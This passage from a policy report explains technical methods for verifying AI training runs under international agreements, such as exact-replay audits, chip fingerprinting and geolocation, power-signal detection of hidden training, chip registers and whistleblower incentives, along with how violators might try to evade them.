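The methods so far accept an approximate match. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method meant to give an auditor exactly the same weights as the trainer, even on a different type of chip. Exact agreement makes it much easier to find where two accounts of a run differ.

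Both sides save a hash of the weights at every checkpoint and combine the hashes in pairs until a single hash stands for the whole run. If the two final hashes match, the audit is over. If they don't, the two sides compare the hashes for each half of the run, then for each half of the part that contains the first difference, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, about ten comparisons are enough to find the last checkpoint on which they agree. A judge then has to recompute only the work between that checkpoint and the next. A trainer that refuses to share a hash fails the audit.

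Changing one digit of the input changes its hash completely, so rounding differences between chips would make every audit fail. Srivastava and colleagues compute with extra digits and round after each layer, which removes the differences except in values close to a rounding boundary. If the trainer's chip gives 2.4999 and the auditor's gives 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice when its own value is close to the boundary.

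Researchers trained an image model with 23 million weights from scratch and fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 117 million, using three types of Nvidia chip. Every pairing of trainer and auditor ended with identical weights, and the auditor corrected only 20 to 25 values per training step. Training with logging took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary training, and the audit took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Cryptographic proofs avoid a second run but are far slower. One such system took 22 minutes for one training step on a small image model, compared with six seconds for this method.

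The main obstacle is storage. The logs for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per 512-token step. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would produce nearly 600 petabytes, and this estimate doesn't account for V3 doing much more work per token than GPT-2. The auditor uses only a tiny fraction of the logged values, so the researchers hope to predict which ones matter and store only those.

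### Whether a replay could reveal the chip

Proof-of-learning can't identify the chip that trained a model. Jia and colleagues designed it to work when the verifier uses different hardware, so it tolerates the differences in results that would identify the chip.

Srivastava and colleagues' results suggest that replaying part of the training and requiring an exact match could identify the type of chip used. Their repeated runs on one type of chip gave identical weights, while runs on different types diverged. An inspector with exact checkpoints could repeat the same segment on an H800, a B200 and a GB200, and see which one reproduces the next checkpoint digit for digit. This test might not distinguish closely related chips such as the H100 and H800.

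Nobody in these studies tried this on a large run, and it would probably be difficult. The inspector would need the same software and the same division of work among the chips, and the developer would have to use repeatable training routines. Jia and colleagues found that repeated runs of their smaller model still drifted by 0.57 after they switched on PyTorch's settings for repeatable arithmetic. An exact match would therefore be strong evidence for the declared chip, but a mismatch could have an innocent cause.

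Rounding logs make this kind of identification harder because they are meant to give every chip the same result. The number of corrections would still provide some information, since an auditor using the trainer's type of chip should need none, while an auditor using another type would need about 20 per step. Coarser rounding removes this difference. When the researchers kept 27 bits of precision instead of 32, the auditor needed no corrections on any chip. The parties to an agreement would therefore have to choose between a record that auditors can check on any chip and one that helps to reveal which chip made it.

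### Where a chip is

None of these records shows where the chips stood. The usual proposal is to send a chip a question from a server at a known place and time the answer. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the distance can't exceed

d = 300 × (t − c) ÷ 2

where t is the total delay in milliseconds and c is the time the chip needs to compute its answer. If the reply takes 12 milliseconds and the computation takes 2, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Servers in several countries can narrow this down.

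The inspector must know that the right chip answered. Current methods rely on a secret key inside the chip, but an owner with the right laboratory equipment might extract the key, move the chip and leave a decoy to reply. Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by its tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes the chip's cores race repeatedly to add one to a shared counter. The differences affect which core wins each race, and the resulting sequence serves as the chip's signature. The server chooses a new seed for each question, which changes the races, so an owner can't reuse an old answer. The manufacturer would record answers for many seeds before selling the chip.

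Researchers tested 24 H200s, ten times each with two different seeds. A single run identified the chip correctly 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent for guessing. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100 per cent. The researchers did not test whether the chips' signatures survive transport, ageing or changes in temperature, or whether they remain distinct among thousands of chips.

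Timing is a harder problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, far longer than a signal needs to travel. If the owner could make the program 1 per cent faster, the 29 milliseconds saved could hide a move of about 4,350 kilometres, roughly the distance from Singapore to Beijing. To prevent this, the program would have to be much shorter or its running time extremely predictable.

A reliable version would help against the smuggling that The Information described, because chips from dismantled servers would stop responding or respond too late. It would not show who was using a chip, so chips in Malaysia rented to a Chinese company would pass every check.

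### Proposals for agreements between states

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets three goals for verification: finding where AI chips are, showing that known chips aren't doing a forbidden large run, and checking that a model's test results are genuine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the work into four questions:

| Question | Possible evidence |
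|---|---|
| Did the declared runs happen as the developer says? | Transcripts, re-running of segments |
| Did those runs obey the rules? | Tests of the models and data on a trusted cluster |
| Did known data centres also do undeclared work? | Power meters, devices that record network traffic |
| Are there unknown data centres? | Tracking of chips from the factory, whistleblowers, intelligence |

Much of the 2026 work concerns the third question. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier hash and time-stamp all traffic in and out of a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The verifier would need to see the contents only if it asked for an explanation.

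*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses a power meter outside the chips to detect training. Chips work in step during training, so their power use rises and falls regularly. A detector can find this pattern even when the operator has declared that the chips only answer users' questions. It caught most hidden runs within a day. With the best attempt at concealment, about one run in seven was still undetected after a day, but training the model equally well took 93 per cent more computing.

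Electrical signals are less reliable when the verifier doesn't know what normal work looks like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) found that its check worked only when its reference recordings included every declared type of work. Inspectors would have to update the recordings whenever an operator started a new type of work.

The first question is easier to answer if the developer doesn't write the record. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype in which an engineer submits a model, data and settings to a platform, which trains the model and produces a signed record with hashes of the files. Anyone can check later whether someone has altered the files. So far the prototype handles only small models for tables and images, and people must trust whoever runs the platform instead of the developer. For a large Chinese model, the operator might be a Chinese cloud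 company.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a cheater needs to defeat the checks for only one of the four questions and will choose the easiest. If the checks for the first three questions each catch 99 per cent of violations and the search for unknown data centres catches 30 per cent, a careful violator will build an unknown data centre, and the whole system will catch about 30 per cent.

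### The cluster nobody declared

If a forbidden run uses only undeclared chips, f is zero among the declared ones, so the sampling formula gives a chance of discovery of 1 − 1ⁿ, which is zero for any number of inspections. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that transcripts have the same limit, since their method can't reveal a model that the developer never disclosed. They therefore compare it to inspections of declared missile launchers under the New START treaty, not to the IAEA's monitoring of uranium enrichment.

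Undeclared chips are plentiful. DePue's estimate of the computing power used to train Kimi K3 is only about 1.5 per cent of Epoch AI's central estimate of the amount smuggled into China. If an agreement began by registering only new chips, enough old ones would remain unregistered for many runs of that size, at least until newer chips made them uncompetitive. Shavit also expects some chips to be exempt, because many data centres use the same hardware for work such as climate modelling.

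Shavit proposes a register of chips that begins at the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at the 14-nanometre level or better, the kind used for efficient AI training. Monitors could count the chips there and update the register with each sale, so that every chip always had a responsible owner. If 50,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed imported really were gone, an inspector who asked to see ten chips picked at random from such a register would have had a 99 per cent chance of picking at least one that the company couldn't produce. The register would need China's agreement to cover chips made in Chinese factories.

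The people who build a model are another source of evidence, and large models need large teams. The published lists of contributors name 287 people for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one would do so. For a group of 30, the chance would be 26 per cent. These figures are probably too high, because a government that wanted to hide a run would choose a small, loyal team, and AI systems that do more of the engineering will make small teams more practical. The paper suggests regular private meetings between employees and inspectors, and rewards for those who come forward.

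Satellite images and records of equipment purchases can point to a hidden data centre, but they work poorly if the owner builds underground or splits the training among many small sites. Whistleblowers and chip tracking would still work.

An undeclared run may also be discovered when its owner publishes the model. If an agreement required a transcript for every large model, the developer would have to admit that it had none or invent one that ended at exactly the published weights. Investigators could then compare the transcript with the weights. If the weights showed starting values from Blackwell chips but the transcript named only Hopper chips, that would be the kind of contradiction the IAEA found in North Korea's plutonium. If the developer kept the model for its own use, investigators would have no weights to compare.
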